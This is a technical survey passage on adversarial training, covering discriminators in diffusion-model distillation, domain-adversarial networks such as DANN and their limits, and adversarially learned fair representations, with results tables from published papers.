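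Donahue and colleagues proved that the encoder and generator invert each other when the game reaches its optimum. In their experiments, the two were approximate inverses but rarely exact ones.

Donahue and colleagues wanted codes useful for other tasks, such as classifying images, and in 2016 BiGAN's codes were competitive with those of other methods that learned without labels. Other ways of training encoders have since replaced BiGAN. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) names DINOv3 and Perception Encoder as examples of modern image encoders, and also tests SigLIP2. SigLIP2 learns mainly by matching images with their captions, and DINOv3 mainly by producing consistent features for different views of the same image. Neither needs a discriminator. Researchers now often build discriminators on top of such encoders, as ROAD does.

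### Discriminators in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many steps, have largely replaced GANs for image generation, but discriminators still help to train many diffusion models. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2026) identifies two main uses of discriminators in this training.

Discriminators have been used to train the autoencoders of latent diffusion models. A latent diffusion model removes noise from a compact code, and the autoencoder's decoder then turns the code into an image. Training the autoencoder on reconstruction error alone makes the images blurry, for the same reason as in pix2pix, so developers add a discriminator that judges patches of the decoded image.

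The other use is to reduce the number of steps. A discriminator evaluates only the finished output, so the generator can learn to produce an image in one or a few steps without imitating each step of the slow model.

In *Stable Audio 3*, Evans, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a family of models that generate music and sound effects. They use discriminators to train both the autoencoder and the generator. The autoencoder shortens a recording by a factor of 4,096 and learns partly from a relativistic GAN loss. The generator goes through ordinary diffusion training and a preliminary stage that cuts the number of generation steps before it trains against a discriminator. The largest model produces up to 6 minutes 20 seconds of audio in 1.8 seconds on a data-centre processor.

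Other one-step methods combine a discriminator with a loss that trains the generator to match the output distribution of a slower model. Feng, Cui and colleagues (*One-Forcing*, 2026) found that the matching loss alone left one-step videos blurry. Adding a discriminator trained on real videos gave the best result in their comparison of one-step generators that build a video frame by frame or in short blocks.

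### ROAD: one loss and three stabilisers

ROAD, released in October 2026, uses a GAN loss alone to turn a slow text-to-image diffusion model, such as SDXL, into a generator that maps noise and a text prompt to an image in a single pass. The generator starts as a copy of the trained diffusion model, and the original is not used again during training.

The discriminator begins with a frozen DINOv3 encoder, and ROAD takes features from four of its depths. A fixed set of random weights mixes these features, so that the discriminator can't rely on a few dominant ones. Small trainable networks, called heads, then compare the mixed features with the words of the prompt and give a separate score, D_i, for each position in the image at each depth. With softplus(u) = log(1 + e^u), the losses are

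discriminator: average over i of [ softplus(−D_i(real)) + softplus(D_i(generated)) ]

generator: average over i of softplus(−D_i(generated))

This is the non-saturating loss from 2014, applied to each score separately. If the probability p is the sigmoid of the score D_i, softplus(−D_i) equals −log p.

Three measures keep the training stable. The first limits how strongly the heads can amplify small changes in their input, and training collapsed without it. The heads are Transformers, networks that learn which parts of the image to relate to each other.

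The second measure redraws the random mixing weights every 5,000 steps. With fixed weights, the images improved quickly and then slowly got worse. Li and colleagues suspected that the generator and discriminator had adapted to one particular mixture of features. When they replaced the weights in a trained discriminator, the gap between its scores for real and generated images fell from about 5 to about 0. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because scrambling a network's inputs will usually make it fail.

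In a second, more informative test, Li and colleagues trained new linear classifiers to separate real from generated images, using either the original mixture of features or a new one. The images were harder to separate with the original mixture, so the generator had removed more of the differences visible in that mixture than of those visible in others.

The third measure changes the R1 gradient penalty. The usual version averages all the scores and penalises the slope of the average. If two scores have slopes of 3 and −3 with respect to one pixel, their average has a slope of 0, so the penalty is 0 even though both scores are sensitive to that pixel. ROAD instead averages the squared slopes, which gives 9.

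Computing every slope separately would be slow, so ROAD gives each score a random sign, adds the signed scores, and squares the slope of the total. In the example, this gives 36 or 0 with equal probability, so the average is 18, and dividing by the number of scores gives 9 again.

The table shows how the FID of one-step SDXL changed with each measure.

| Discriminator | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
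| Convolutional heads | 19.02 |
| Transformer heads without limits | Training collapsed |
| Transformer heads with limits | 14.54 |
| With redrawn mixing weights as well | 12.08 |
| With the new gradient penalty as well | 11.03 |

SDXL scored 19.29 with many steps, and the best of the other one-step methods scored 15.23. The one-step generator can beat the model it came from because it learns from real images, and FID measures similarity to real images. ROAD's figure probably makes it look somewhat better than it is, because Li and colleagues measured its FID every 500 training steps and reported the best result, but tested most rivals using a single released version.

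On SD3.5-M, a newer diffusion model, ROAD reached an FID of 13.73 in one step, compared with the original model's 18.01 in 40 steps. But it scored lower than the best four-step methods on automatic predictors of human preference.

Results are also still sensitive to the balance between the generator and the discriminator. Without the new penalty, a larger DINOv3 encoder raised the FID from 12.08 to 16.33, and a smaller one raised it to 15.14.

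### The same model with and without a GAN loss

ROAD's results don't isolate the effect of the discriminator, because the methods it was compared with differ from it in many other ways. In September 2026, Lin and colleagues ran a closer comparison. They continued training DeCo, a diffusion model that produces pixels without a decoder, both with and without an added GAN loss. The loss used a discriminator built on a frozen DINOv2 encoder. Both runs had the same starting point, data and length, and the number of steps needed to make an image stayed the same.

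| Measure | Without GAN loss | With GAN loss |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 33.27 | 28.59 |
| Recall | 0.361 | 0.406 |
| Agreement with the prompt, out of 100 | 81.6 | 83.3 |

Recall rose, so the gain in realism didn't come from producing a narrower range of images. A second pixel model, PixelGen, also improved on every measure.

Most of the change was in fine detail. The power in a photograph falls roughly as spatial frequency raised to the power −α, so a larger α means less fine detail. The real photographs in the test had an α of about 2.19, while DeCo's images had too little fine detail, with an α of 2.59. The GAN loss brought this down to 2.24. Sharpening the images to give them a similar amount of fine detail improved the FID only to 32.3, so the improvement from the GAN loss also depended on what detail it added.

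Lin and colleagues also tried a perceptual loss, which compares the features of each output with those of its target image. It added fine detail too, but made the colours duller and worsened the FID to 34.1.

The benefit did not extend to the two latent diffusion models that Lin and colleagues tested. Adding a discriminator like DeCo's to one of them, PixArt, raised the FID from 33.70 to 34.25 and cut recall from 0.433 to 0.188. They attribute this mainly to the frozen decoder, which weakens the effect that changes in the latent code have on fine detail. They measured a response 3.5 to 11 times weaker than when a model changes pixels directly.

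The encoder inside the discriminator also matters. Discriminators trained from scratch left DeCo's FID between 32.5 and 33.5, while those built on frozen encoders lowered it to between 28.6 and 31.0. Much of the gain may therefore come from the encoder's features, and it is unclear whether the adversary is necessary.

### Matching distributions without a discriminator

In *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (October 2026), Park, Kim and colleagues use frozen encoders without an adversary. They first train a network to restore images that are 80 per cent noise. They then give it pure noise and train it to make the features of its outputs match those of real images. The main version measures the mismatch by an approximate transport cost, similar in spirit to the Wasserstein distance, computed directly from each batch.

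On 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet images, the larger version reached an FID of 1.19 in one step, the best of the one-step generators compared. The comparison did not include GANs, so we can't conclude that the method beats the best GANs.

Even simpler losses worked. One uses only the average distance between feature lists:

loss = average distance(generated, real) − average distance(generated, generated)

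The first term pulls generated images towards real ones, and the second pushes generated images apart so that they don't all become alike. With a smaller network, this loss gave an FID of 1.95, compared with 1.38 for the transport cost.

These losses depend heavily on the first stage of training. Park and colleagues repeated that stage using pure noise as input, which contains no information about the image to restore. After the same second stage, the FID was 65.08, compared with 1.65 when the inputs were the usual 80 per cent noise. ROAD also starts from a trained diffusion model, so neither result shows that its final loss could train a generator from scratch.

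Lin and colleagues' perceptual loss also used pretrained features, but it made DeCo's FID worse. It compared each image with its own target, whereas the GAN loss and Park and colleagues' losses compare sets of generated images with sets of real ones. This suggests that good features and comparing whole distributions matter more than having an adversary, though no experiment here compares a discriminator with a fixed distance while keeping everything else the same.

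## Can an adversary make a network ignore where its data came from?

A classifier trained on one kind of data often does worse on another. For example, a shop might have thousands of book reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable, and want to classify unlabelled reviews of kitchen appliances. In domain adaptation, the learner receives labelled examples from a source (the book reviews) and unlabelled examples from a target (the kitchen reviews), and must predict the target's labels. Domain-adversarial training passes both kinds of data through a single encoder, whereas CycleGAN would translate one kind into the other. It trains the encoder until an adversary cannot tell which representations came from the source. A predictor trained on the source's representations may then also work on the target's.

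### Measuring distance with a classifier

The theory behind this method uses a distance called the H-divergence, where H is a set of classifiers that answer 0 or 1. For each classifier η in H, we compare how often it answers 1 on source data and on target data, and we keep the largest gap:

d_H = 2 × max over η in H of | P_source(η = 1) − P_target(η = 1) |

The result depends on H. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) points out that the distance is always 0 if H contains only the two classifiers that give every input the same answer. If H contains every possible classifier, the distance is 0 only when the two distributions are the same.

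Searching all of H is usually too hard, so researchers use Ben-David's estimate, 2(1 − 2e), where e is the error of a single classifier trained to separate source from target. If the classifier labels 90 per cent of target examples and 10 per cent of source examples as target, its error is 0.1, the gap between the two rates is 0.8, and the estimated distance is 1.6. If the error is 0.5, the classifier labels source and target examples as target at the same rate, so the gap and the estimated distance are 0.

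### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David and colleagues used this distance to limit the error on the target. In the version that Ganin and colleagues give, the following holds for every classifier in H, with a chosen level of confidence:

target error ≤ source error + estimated d_H + sampling terms + β

The source error is the share of labelled training examples that the classifier gets wrong. The distance can be estimated from unlabelled examples from both sides. The sampling terms account for the finite number of examples. They shrink as the samples grow and rise with the flexibility of H, measured by its VC dimension (the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way).

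The last term, β, is at least the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. If no classifier in H has low error on both, a low source error and a small distance do not guarantee a low target error. Computing β requires target labels, which the learner does not have.

The bound can guide design but seldom gives a usable guarantee. With 2,000 examples from each side, linear classifiers on 100 features and 95 per cent confidence, the two sampling terms are about 0.98 and 1.73. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative here even if every other term is zero.

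### Three networks and one update

The domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, trains the encoder to reduce the first two terms. It has three parts: an encoder, which Ganin and colleagues call the feature extractor, a label predictor, and a domain classifier. The domain classifier is the adversary, and guesses whether a representation came from the source or the target. The objective is the common template, with the origin of the data as the attribute to hide:

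E = label loss on source − λ × (domain loss on source + domain loss on target),

where each loss is an average log loss.

In the image experiments, one update uses a batch of 128 images:

1. The encoder computes representations for 64 labelled source images and 64 unlabelled target images.
2. The predictor classifies the source images, which gives the label loss.
3. The adversary guesses the origin of all 128 images, which gives the domain loss.
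4. The predictor's parameters take a step that lowers the label loss, and the adversary's take a step that lowers the domain loss.
5. Each encoder parameter w takes a step of its own, w ← w − μ × (slope of label loss − λ × slope of domain loss), where μ is the learning rate.

As an invented example of the last step, suppose the label loss has a slope of 0.5 with respect to w and the domain loss has a slope of −0.2. With μ = 0.1 and λ = 1, w changes by −0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2) = −0.07. Ordinary training on both tasks would add the slopes and change w by only −0.03. The larger decrease in w lowers the label loss and raises the adversary's domain loss.

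The only unusual part is the minus sign in front of λ, which the gradient reversal layer supplies. This layer sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no parameters to learn. It passes the representation forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. Ganin and Lempitsky describe it as a "pseudo-function" with two incompatible definitions, R(x) = x and dR/dx = −λ. Standard software can implement both, so a single ordinary training pass updates all three parts.

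Simultaneous updates like these can spiral away from a saddle point, as happened in the game V = xy, so Ganin and Lempitsky's claim that the updates converge to one is too strong.

Early in training the adversary's gradient is mostly noise, so Ganin and colleagues increase λ gradually for the encoder. It starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by the halfway point. The adversary trains at full strength throughout. After training, only the encoder and the predictor are used.

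### Digits, signs and reviews

The main image experiments compare three networks with the same design. One is trained on the source alone, one is a DANN, and one is trained on labelled target data to give a rough upper bound on performance. The targets include MNIST-M, which blends MNIST digits into patches of colour photographs, and SVHN, which contains street photographs of house numbers. Two of the sources are synthetic: about 500,000 images of numbers rendered in Windows fonts, and 100,000 images of traffic signs.

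| Source → target | Source only | DANN | Trained on target | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% | 56% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 80% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 43% |
| Synthetic signs → real signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 46% |

The last column follows from the other three. (For MNIST-M, the paper prints 52.9 per cent, which doesn't fit its own accuracies.)

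The method failed from MNIST to SVHN, where accuracy stayed at about 25 per cent with or without the adversary. Ganin and colleagues suggest this is probably because SVHN is more varied, so a network trained on it already mixes the representations of the two datasets to some extent, while a network trained on MNIST keeps them far apart.

The Amazon review experiment covers books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, which gives twelve source-target pairs. Each learner received 2,000 labelled source reviews, and DANN also received 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. The label was whether the product had more than three stars. DANN beat the same network without an adversary on nine pairs, tied on one and lost on two. Average accuracy rose only from 76.1 to 76.3 per cent. A statistical test gave a probability of 0.87 that DANN was the better method, but it did not measure the size of the improvement.

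Changing the input features in the same experiment helped far more. Ganin and colleagues replaced the word counts with features from a stack of denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore corrupted inputs. The plain network's average rose to 80.3 per cent, and adding the adversary raised it to 81.3. Yet source and target were easier to tell apart in the autoencoder features than in the word counts. Ganin and colleagues remark that this seems to contradict the theory. It doesn't strictly do so, because the theory gives an upper bound on the error, and that bound can rise while the error falls. The result does show that adaptation can improve without a smaller distance between source and target.

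### A perfect alignment that fails

A smaller distance is also not sufficient, even together with a low source error. Zhao and colleagues prove this with an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 for those above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 for those below 1½. A simple rule that answers 1 only for numbers between −½ and 1½ is right for every source and target input.

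If the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no adversary can do better than chance. But the two sets now have opposite labels at every point. For example, the source input −0.2 and the target input 1.8 both become 0.8, but the source input has label 1 and the target input has label 0. Any classifier is therefore right for one set and wrong for the other at each point, so the source error and the target error always add up to 1, and a predictor that learns the source perfectly gets every target example wrong.

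In the Ben-David bound, the encoder reduced the distance to 0 but raised the best joint error from 0 to 1. Training measures the drop in distance but cannot measure the rise in joint error.

A better encoder maps each target input x to 2 − x, which flips the interval instead of sliding it. The target is again spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the source error is again 0, but this time the labels agree. Training can't distinguish the two encoders because they get identical scores on everything it measures, even though the target error is 0 for this encoder and 1 for the other. CycleGAN's swapped beach and forest were the same problem.

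Zhao and colleagues give a new bound that replaces the term β with the average disagreement between the true labelling rules of source and target. In the example, one rule fitted both sets before the encoder moved them, so the alignment created the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues also prove that alignment forces errors when the class proportions differ between the two sets, which matters for fairness too.

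Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four pairs of real digit sets. Accuracy on the target rose sharply in fewer than ten iterations and then declined slowly, even as accuracy on the source kept improving. This fits their theory, but ordinary overfitting to the source could produce the same curve. Ganin and colleagues had earlier seen a similar slight decline on photographs of office objects, and it became much worse when they switched the adversary off.

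### Aligning classes and reweighting

One response is to align each class separately, so that favourable book reviews match favourable kitchen reviews. The target data has no labels, so the conditional domain-adversarial network (CDAN) uses the predictor's guesses instead. *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (2025) explains that CDAN's adversary receives the representation together with the class predictions, whereas DANN's adversary receives only the representation.

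This can help during training, when the adversary might otherwise pair up the wrong clusters, but it doesn't resolve the counterexample. There the two sets of representations match exactly. Equal representations get equal predictions, so the pairs of representation and prediction also match exactly, and the adversary still has no difference to detect.

Another reply is to reweight the source data when class proportions differ. If half the source reviews are favourable but 80 per cent of the target reviews are, aligning the two sets perfectly means matching some favourable target reviews with unfavourable source ones. Counting each favourable source review 1.6 times and each unfavourable one 0.4 times gives the source the target's proportions, so alignment no longer forces this mismatch. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) develops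 theory for the case in which the representations within each class have the same distribution in source and target, and only the class proportions differ. Without target labels, the weights have to be estimated, and nobody can check directly that the distributions within each class match.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) raised a similar objection at the same time as Zhao and colleagues. It shows that when source and target don't overlap, adaptation is impossible in general unless the designer assumes something more about how they are related.

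*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) shows with simulated data that a wrong assumption about the type of shift can lower accuracy. It compares reweighting methods with methods that map the source onto the target. When only the class proportions changed, one mapping method cut accuracy from 0.85 to 0.57, while reweighting left it between 0.83 and 0.86. When the classes themselves had moved, the same mapping method raised accuracy from 0.66 to 0.82, as good as training on the target, while reweighting gave 0.64 to 0.71. With real data, the type of shift is usually unknown.

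### Choosing settings without target labels

Someone who adapts a network has no target labels for checking their choices of λ, learning rate and stopping point. To check them for the Amazon reviews, Ganin and colleagues trained a classifier on the source data, used it to label the target data, and trained a second classifier on those guessed labels. They then tested the second classifier on the source data, where the true labels are known.

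*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check* (2021) found that most published code used the target labels to choose its settings, regardless of what the papers described. With settings chosen this way, newer methods appeared to beat DANN by more than 20 points, but few papers included a new run of DANN.

How a model is selected can determine whether adaptation helps. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) tested twelve pairs of image styles, such as clip art and photographs. When target labels guided the selection, average accuracy was 50.3 per cent for plain training on the source, 57.2 for DANN and 57.3 for CDAN. Without target labels to guide the selection, many adaptation methods did worse than the unadapted network.

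Lalou and colleagues found that circular validation was the best of the label-free checks. Its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with true accuracy, yet a near-perfect score could still go with an accuracy anywhere between 0.5 and 1. They then compared deep networks whose settings had been chosen without target labels:

| Data | Source only | DANN | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
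| Office objects (Office-31) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Household and office objects (Office-Home) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Brain recordings | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The adversary improved results on images, but the gains were small compared with the remaining gap. On the brain recordings, which had only 288 examples per person, it made results considerably worse.

### Large benchmarks

Digits and clip art are convenient tests, but classifying them has little practical use. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) collected shifts that arise in practice and tested plain training and DANN on six of them. They used labelled data from a third group of domains, such as another hospital, to choose the training settings. Higher scores are better, but the scale differs from row to row.

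| Task | What is new in the target | Plain training | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in camera-trap photographs | Camera | 32.2 | 31.9 |
| Land use in satellite images | Year | 34.8 | 34.6 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 82.0 | 68.4 |
| Wealth of an area from satellite images | Country | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Biological activity of molecules | Molecular structure | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| Star ratings of reviews | Reviewer | 54.2 | 53.3 |

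DANN did worse on all six. The first two gaps are smaller than the variation between training runs, and the tumour scores varied by 7 to 9 points from run to run, so that gap is less certain than its size suggests. A faulty implementation is unlikely to be the cause, because the same code beat plain training at adapting from photographs to sketches. The unlabelled slides were useful when no adversary was involved. A network that first learned general features from them and then trained on the labelled slides reached 91.4 per cent.

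Domain generalization is a harder version of the problem that allows no target data in training. The adversary is trained to distinguish several sources, in the hope that features common to all of them will also suit a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) used a test suite called DomainBed to compare plain training with eight alternatives under equal conditions, and found that plain training was as good as the best of them.

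Later reports on the same suite give similar results for plain training but different results for DANN. The earlier figures below for PACS come from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025); PACS is a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The earlier figures for Office-Home and DomainNet come from *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (2023). The 2026 figures come from *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*.

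| Data | Plain, earlier | DANN, earlier | Plain, 2026 | DANN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 79.4 |
| Office-Home | 65.7 | 64.9 | 66.6 | 59.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 38.3 | 41.6 | 31.6 |

The plain training results differ by less than 2 points between reports, and the DANN results by 4 to 7, most likely because DANN depends more on how it was tuned. A single unfavourable figure is therefore weak evidence against DANN. But DANN trails plain training in every row of both reports except one in the 2025 source, for a collection of photographs called VLCS, where DANN scored 78.6 and plain training 77.5.

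DANN is now used mainly as a point of comparison. *EmoPhone* (2026), a data set for recognising emotions from phones and wearable devices, includes it as the standard adversarial baseline. Class-wise alignment has not clearly replaced it. In *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), where all networks started from random parameters, the class-wise method CDAN scored below DANN on all six pairs of office-object sets. On one pair, CDAN scored 28.3 per cent and DANN 67.5. Ganin and colleagues had reached 99.2 per cent on that pair with the adversary and 97.8 without it, both times using a network already trained on ImageNet. The networks differ in other ways too, but pretraining probably accounts for much more of the 99.2 per cent than alignment does.

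An adversary can make some difference even where plain training fails completely. *MASH-Bench* (2026) tests classifiers of mass-shooting risk on records from a source they did not train on. For one such source, the baseline found none of the cases in the highest risk class, and neither did two other adaptation methods. DANN found 28 per cent on average, but most of the records it flagged were false alarms.

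## Can an adversary make a representation fair?

Domain-adversarial training hides whether an example came from the source or target domain. The same kind of training can instead hide a person's sex or race, producing a representation that gives later classifiers little basis for treating the groups differently. A bank could then share these representations with other firms without having to check how each firm uses them.

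### Deleting the sensitive column

Deleting the sensitive column leaves other variables that depend on it. It can also remove the information needed to correct for them. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) shows this loss with artificial data. Each person has a group label r, either 0 or 1, and a hidden quantity that averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. The model receives r and a noisy measurement u of the hidden quantity, and predicts an outcome that depends on a second noisy measurement of the same quantity.

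An ordinary logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability with the sigmoid function σ, learned roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7r). Without r, the model would still use u, which is higher on average in group 1. For example, a rule that predicts a positive outcome whenever u is above 0 would do so for 50 per cent of group 0 and 76 per cent of group 1. When Zhang and colleagues added an adversary, the model learned σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). The difference u − r has the same distribution in both groups, so the prediction no longer depends on the group. However, the model needs the sensitive column, r, to compute that difference.

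### The method of Edwards and Storkey

Edwards and Storkey follow the common template, with a task loss made up of a reconstruction term and a prediction term:

min over encoder, decoder and predictor, max over adversary, of αC + βD + γE

C is the decoder's reconstruction error, D is the adversary's success, and E is the predictor's log loss. Someone who needs the representation for only one prediction can set α to 0, while a larger α keeps information that other tasks may need. Only E depends on the label being predicted, so records without that label can still help train the other parts.

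The encoder and the adversary normally take gradient steps in turn. Edwards and Storkey also tried skipping the adversary's step when its accuracy was above about 90 per cent, and the encoder's step when the adversary's accuracy was below about 60 per cent. They did this to keep the adversary from becoming too strong or too weak to give useful gradients, and it sometimes improved the results.

They tested the method on two data sets. Adult has census records of 45,222 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Diabetes has about 100,000 hospital records, and the task is to predict whether a patient will return to hospital. The sensitive attribute is race, reduced to whether the patient is Caucasian.

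The rival was a method that Zemel and colleagues had published in 2013. It represents each person by their probabilities of belonging to a few dozen clusters at most, and trains these probabilities to carry no information about the group. The score for both methods was

accuracy − t × gap,

where the gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. An accuracy of 0.84 with a gap of 0.05 scores 0.79 at t = 1 and 0.69 at t = 3. For each method, Edwards and Storkey trained 100 models with random settings, picked the best on validation data for each t from 0 to 3, and scored it on test data. They did this for five random splits of the data.

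The adversarial method had the higher average score at every t on both data sets. On Adult, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero at most values of t, and on Diabetes it did up to about t = 2. But five splits is a small number. The tests also used a predictor trained together with the encoder, so they don't show how fair a different classifier trained later on the same representation would be.

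### Three criteria for fair predictions

The gap in that score measures departures from demographic parity, which requires both groups to receive positive predictions at the same rate. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same false positive rate (the share of actual negatives that the predictor marks as positive) and the same false negative rate (the share of actual positives that it misses). Equal opportunity, as Hardt and colleagues defined it in 2016, requires only equal false negative rates, so that people who qualify for a benefit have the same chance of getting it in either group.

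Suppose 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women have high incomes. A perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds because it makes no errors, but it selects 30 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women, a demographic parity gap of 0.2. Another predictor satisfies demographic parity by selecting 20 of the high-earning men, all 10 high-earning women and 10 other women. It violates equalised odds because it misses a third of the high-earning men and none of the high-earning women.

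### Matching the adversary to the criterion

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, designed a separate adversary score for each criterion. They consider a data owner who sells representations to firms, some indifferent to fairness and others intent on discriminating. For demographic parity, the adversary's score is

(share of group 0 that it identifies correctly) + (share of group 1 that it identifies correctly) − 1,

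which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect adversary. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the true label. Its score is the sum of two such quantities, one computed among people with label 0 and one among people with label 1. For equal opportunity, only the part for label 0 remains, because Madras and colleagues choose to equalise the false positive rate.

The best adversary's score is provably at least as large as the unfairness of any classifier that uses the representation. Suppose a classifier gives positive predictions to 40 per cent of group 0 and 25 per cent of group 1, a gap of 0.15. An adversary can copy it, guessing "group 0" for each positive prediction and "group 1" for each negative one. It then guesses correctly for 40 per cent of group 0 and 75 per cent of group 1. Its score is the sum of these two accuracies minus 1, or 0.40 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.15. The best adversary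 does at least as well, so if its score is close to 0, every classifier must give positive predictions to the two groups at similar rates, even one that a hostile firm designs. Training only approximates the best adversary, so this bound doesn't guarantee that a trained encoder is fair.

Madras and colleagues prefer this score to the log loss because the log loss gives a small group little weight. In their example, 95 per cent of people are in group 0, and the representation is a single bit that is 1 for 3 per cent of group 0 and 40 per cent of group 1. Group 0 is more likely even when the bit is 1, so an adversary trained on log loss always guesses group 0 if it must pick one group, and it scores 0. Guessing group 1 whenever the bit is 1 scores 0.37. The leak does affect the log loss, since the adversary's probability for group 1 is 0.03 when the bit is 0 and 0.4 when it is 1, but knowing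 the bit lowers the loss by only 0.03.

On the Adult dataset, the adversary designed for a fairness criterion tended to give the best accuracy when the allowed violation of that criterion was small. When larger violations were allowed, the results were uneven, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

The transfer experiment by Madras and colleagues tested whether fairness carries over to new predictions, using insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients. The sensitive attribute was whether a patient was over 70. They trained an encoder with a decoder and an equalised-odds adversary, and the adversary received a label indicating each patient's risk of death. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its output for ten new tasks, each predicting whether a patient had made a claim for a particular kind of condition. The table gives the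 average violation of equalised odds over the ten tasks, calculated from the published results. The violation is the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates.

| What the new classifiers used | Average violation |
|---|---|
| The original data | 0.26 |
| Features from a network trained without a fairness term | 0.24 |
| Features from a network with a fairness penalty on its predictions | 0.23 |
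| Features from a network whose adversary received only its predictions and the true labels | 0.25 |
| The adversarially trained representation | 0.16 |

The representation gave the fairest predictions on seven of the ten tasks, with only slightly lower accuracy than the other methods. The fairness violation was still considerable on some tasks, reaching 0.44 on one. The paper reports an average improvement in fairness of about 20 per cent over the original data, but its ten printed results give about 40. A fairness penalty on one prediction did little to make the others fairer, so an owner who doesn't know what buyers will predict has a reason to train the adversary on the representation itself.

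### An adversary that receives only the prediction

Someone who needs a single fair predictor can use a simpler design. The adversary of Zhang and colleagues receives only the predictor's output for demographic parity, and the output together with the true label for equalised odds. Let g be the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the predictor's parameters, and a the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same parameters. The predictor takes a step in the direction opposite to

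g − proj_a(g) − αa,

where proj_a(g) is the part of g that lies along a, and α is the weight on hurting the adversary.

Suppose the predictor has two parameters, with g = (3, 1), a = (1, 0) and α = 1. Without the projection term, the expression is (2, 1), so the step lowers both the first parameter and the adversary's loss. The projection is (3, 0), and subtracting it as well gives (−1, 1), so the step raises the first parameter and the adversary's loss. However, the projection term removes the part of g along a whatever its sign. It therefore also discards steps that would have lowered the predictor's loss while raising the adversary's, leaving only the α term to raise the adversary's loss.

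Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Adult to satisfy equalised odds between the sexes. At first, the results were often closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. It helped to raise α gradually while shrinking the predictor's steps. The final model had these error rates on test data:

| | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, women | 2.5% | 6.5% |
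| False positive rate, men | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate, women | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| False negative rate, men | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 86.0% | 84.5% |

The remaining differences between the sexes are not statistically significant. But the false negative rates became equal almost entirely because the model got worse for men. It correctly identified 222 fewer high-earning men than before and only 2 more high-earning women. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reports a related pattern for eight bias-mitigation methods on tabular data, in which gains for one group came with losses for another.

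Madras and colleagues point out that an adversary that receives only the predictions and labels may be unnecessary. With their score, the highest value such an adversary can reach equals the classifier's violation of the fairness criterion. Training against the best adversary is therefore equivalent to adding that violation directly to the loss, which requires no second network.

### The cost of demographic parity

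A predictor that gives positive predictions to the same share of two groups must make errors if the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who truly have the positive label. Let the base rates be p and q, and let r be the share of each group predicted positive.

In the first group, if r is below p, at least p − r of the people are positives who receive a negative prediction. If r is above p, at least r − p are negatives who receive a positive one. The error rate is therefore at least |p − r|, and in the second group it is at least |q − r|. The distance from p to q can't exceed the distance from p to r plus the distance from r to q, so

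error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ |p − r| + |r − q| ≥ |p − q|.

With base rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.2. If the positive rate is 0.2 in both groups, each group's error can be 0.1. If it is 0.3, the first group's error can be 0, but the second group's is at least 0.2. If the second group is only a third of the population, the overall error can then be as low as 0.07, which doesn't show that all the errors fall in that group.

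Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this bound and a version for approximate parity, in which the sum of the error rates is at least |p − q| minus the parity gap. They also trained a network on the Adult dataset with different weights on the adversary. The base rates in Adult are 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, a difference of 0.197. The last column follows from their bound.

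| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Parity gap | Lowest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
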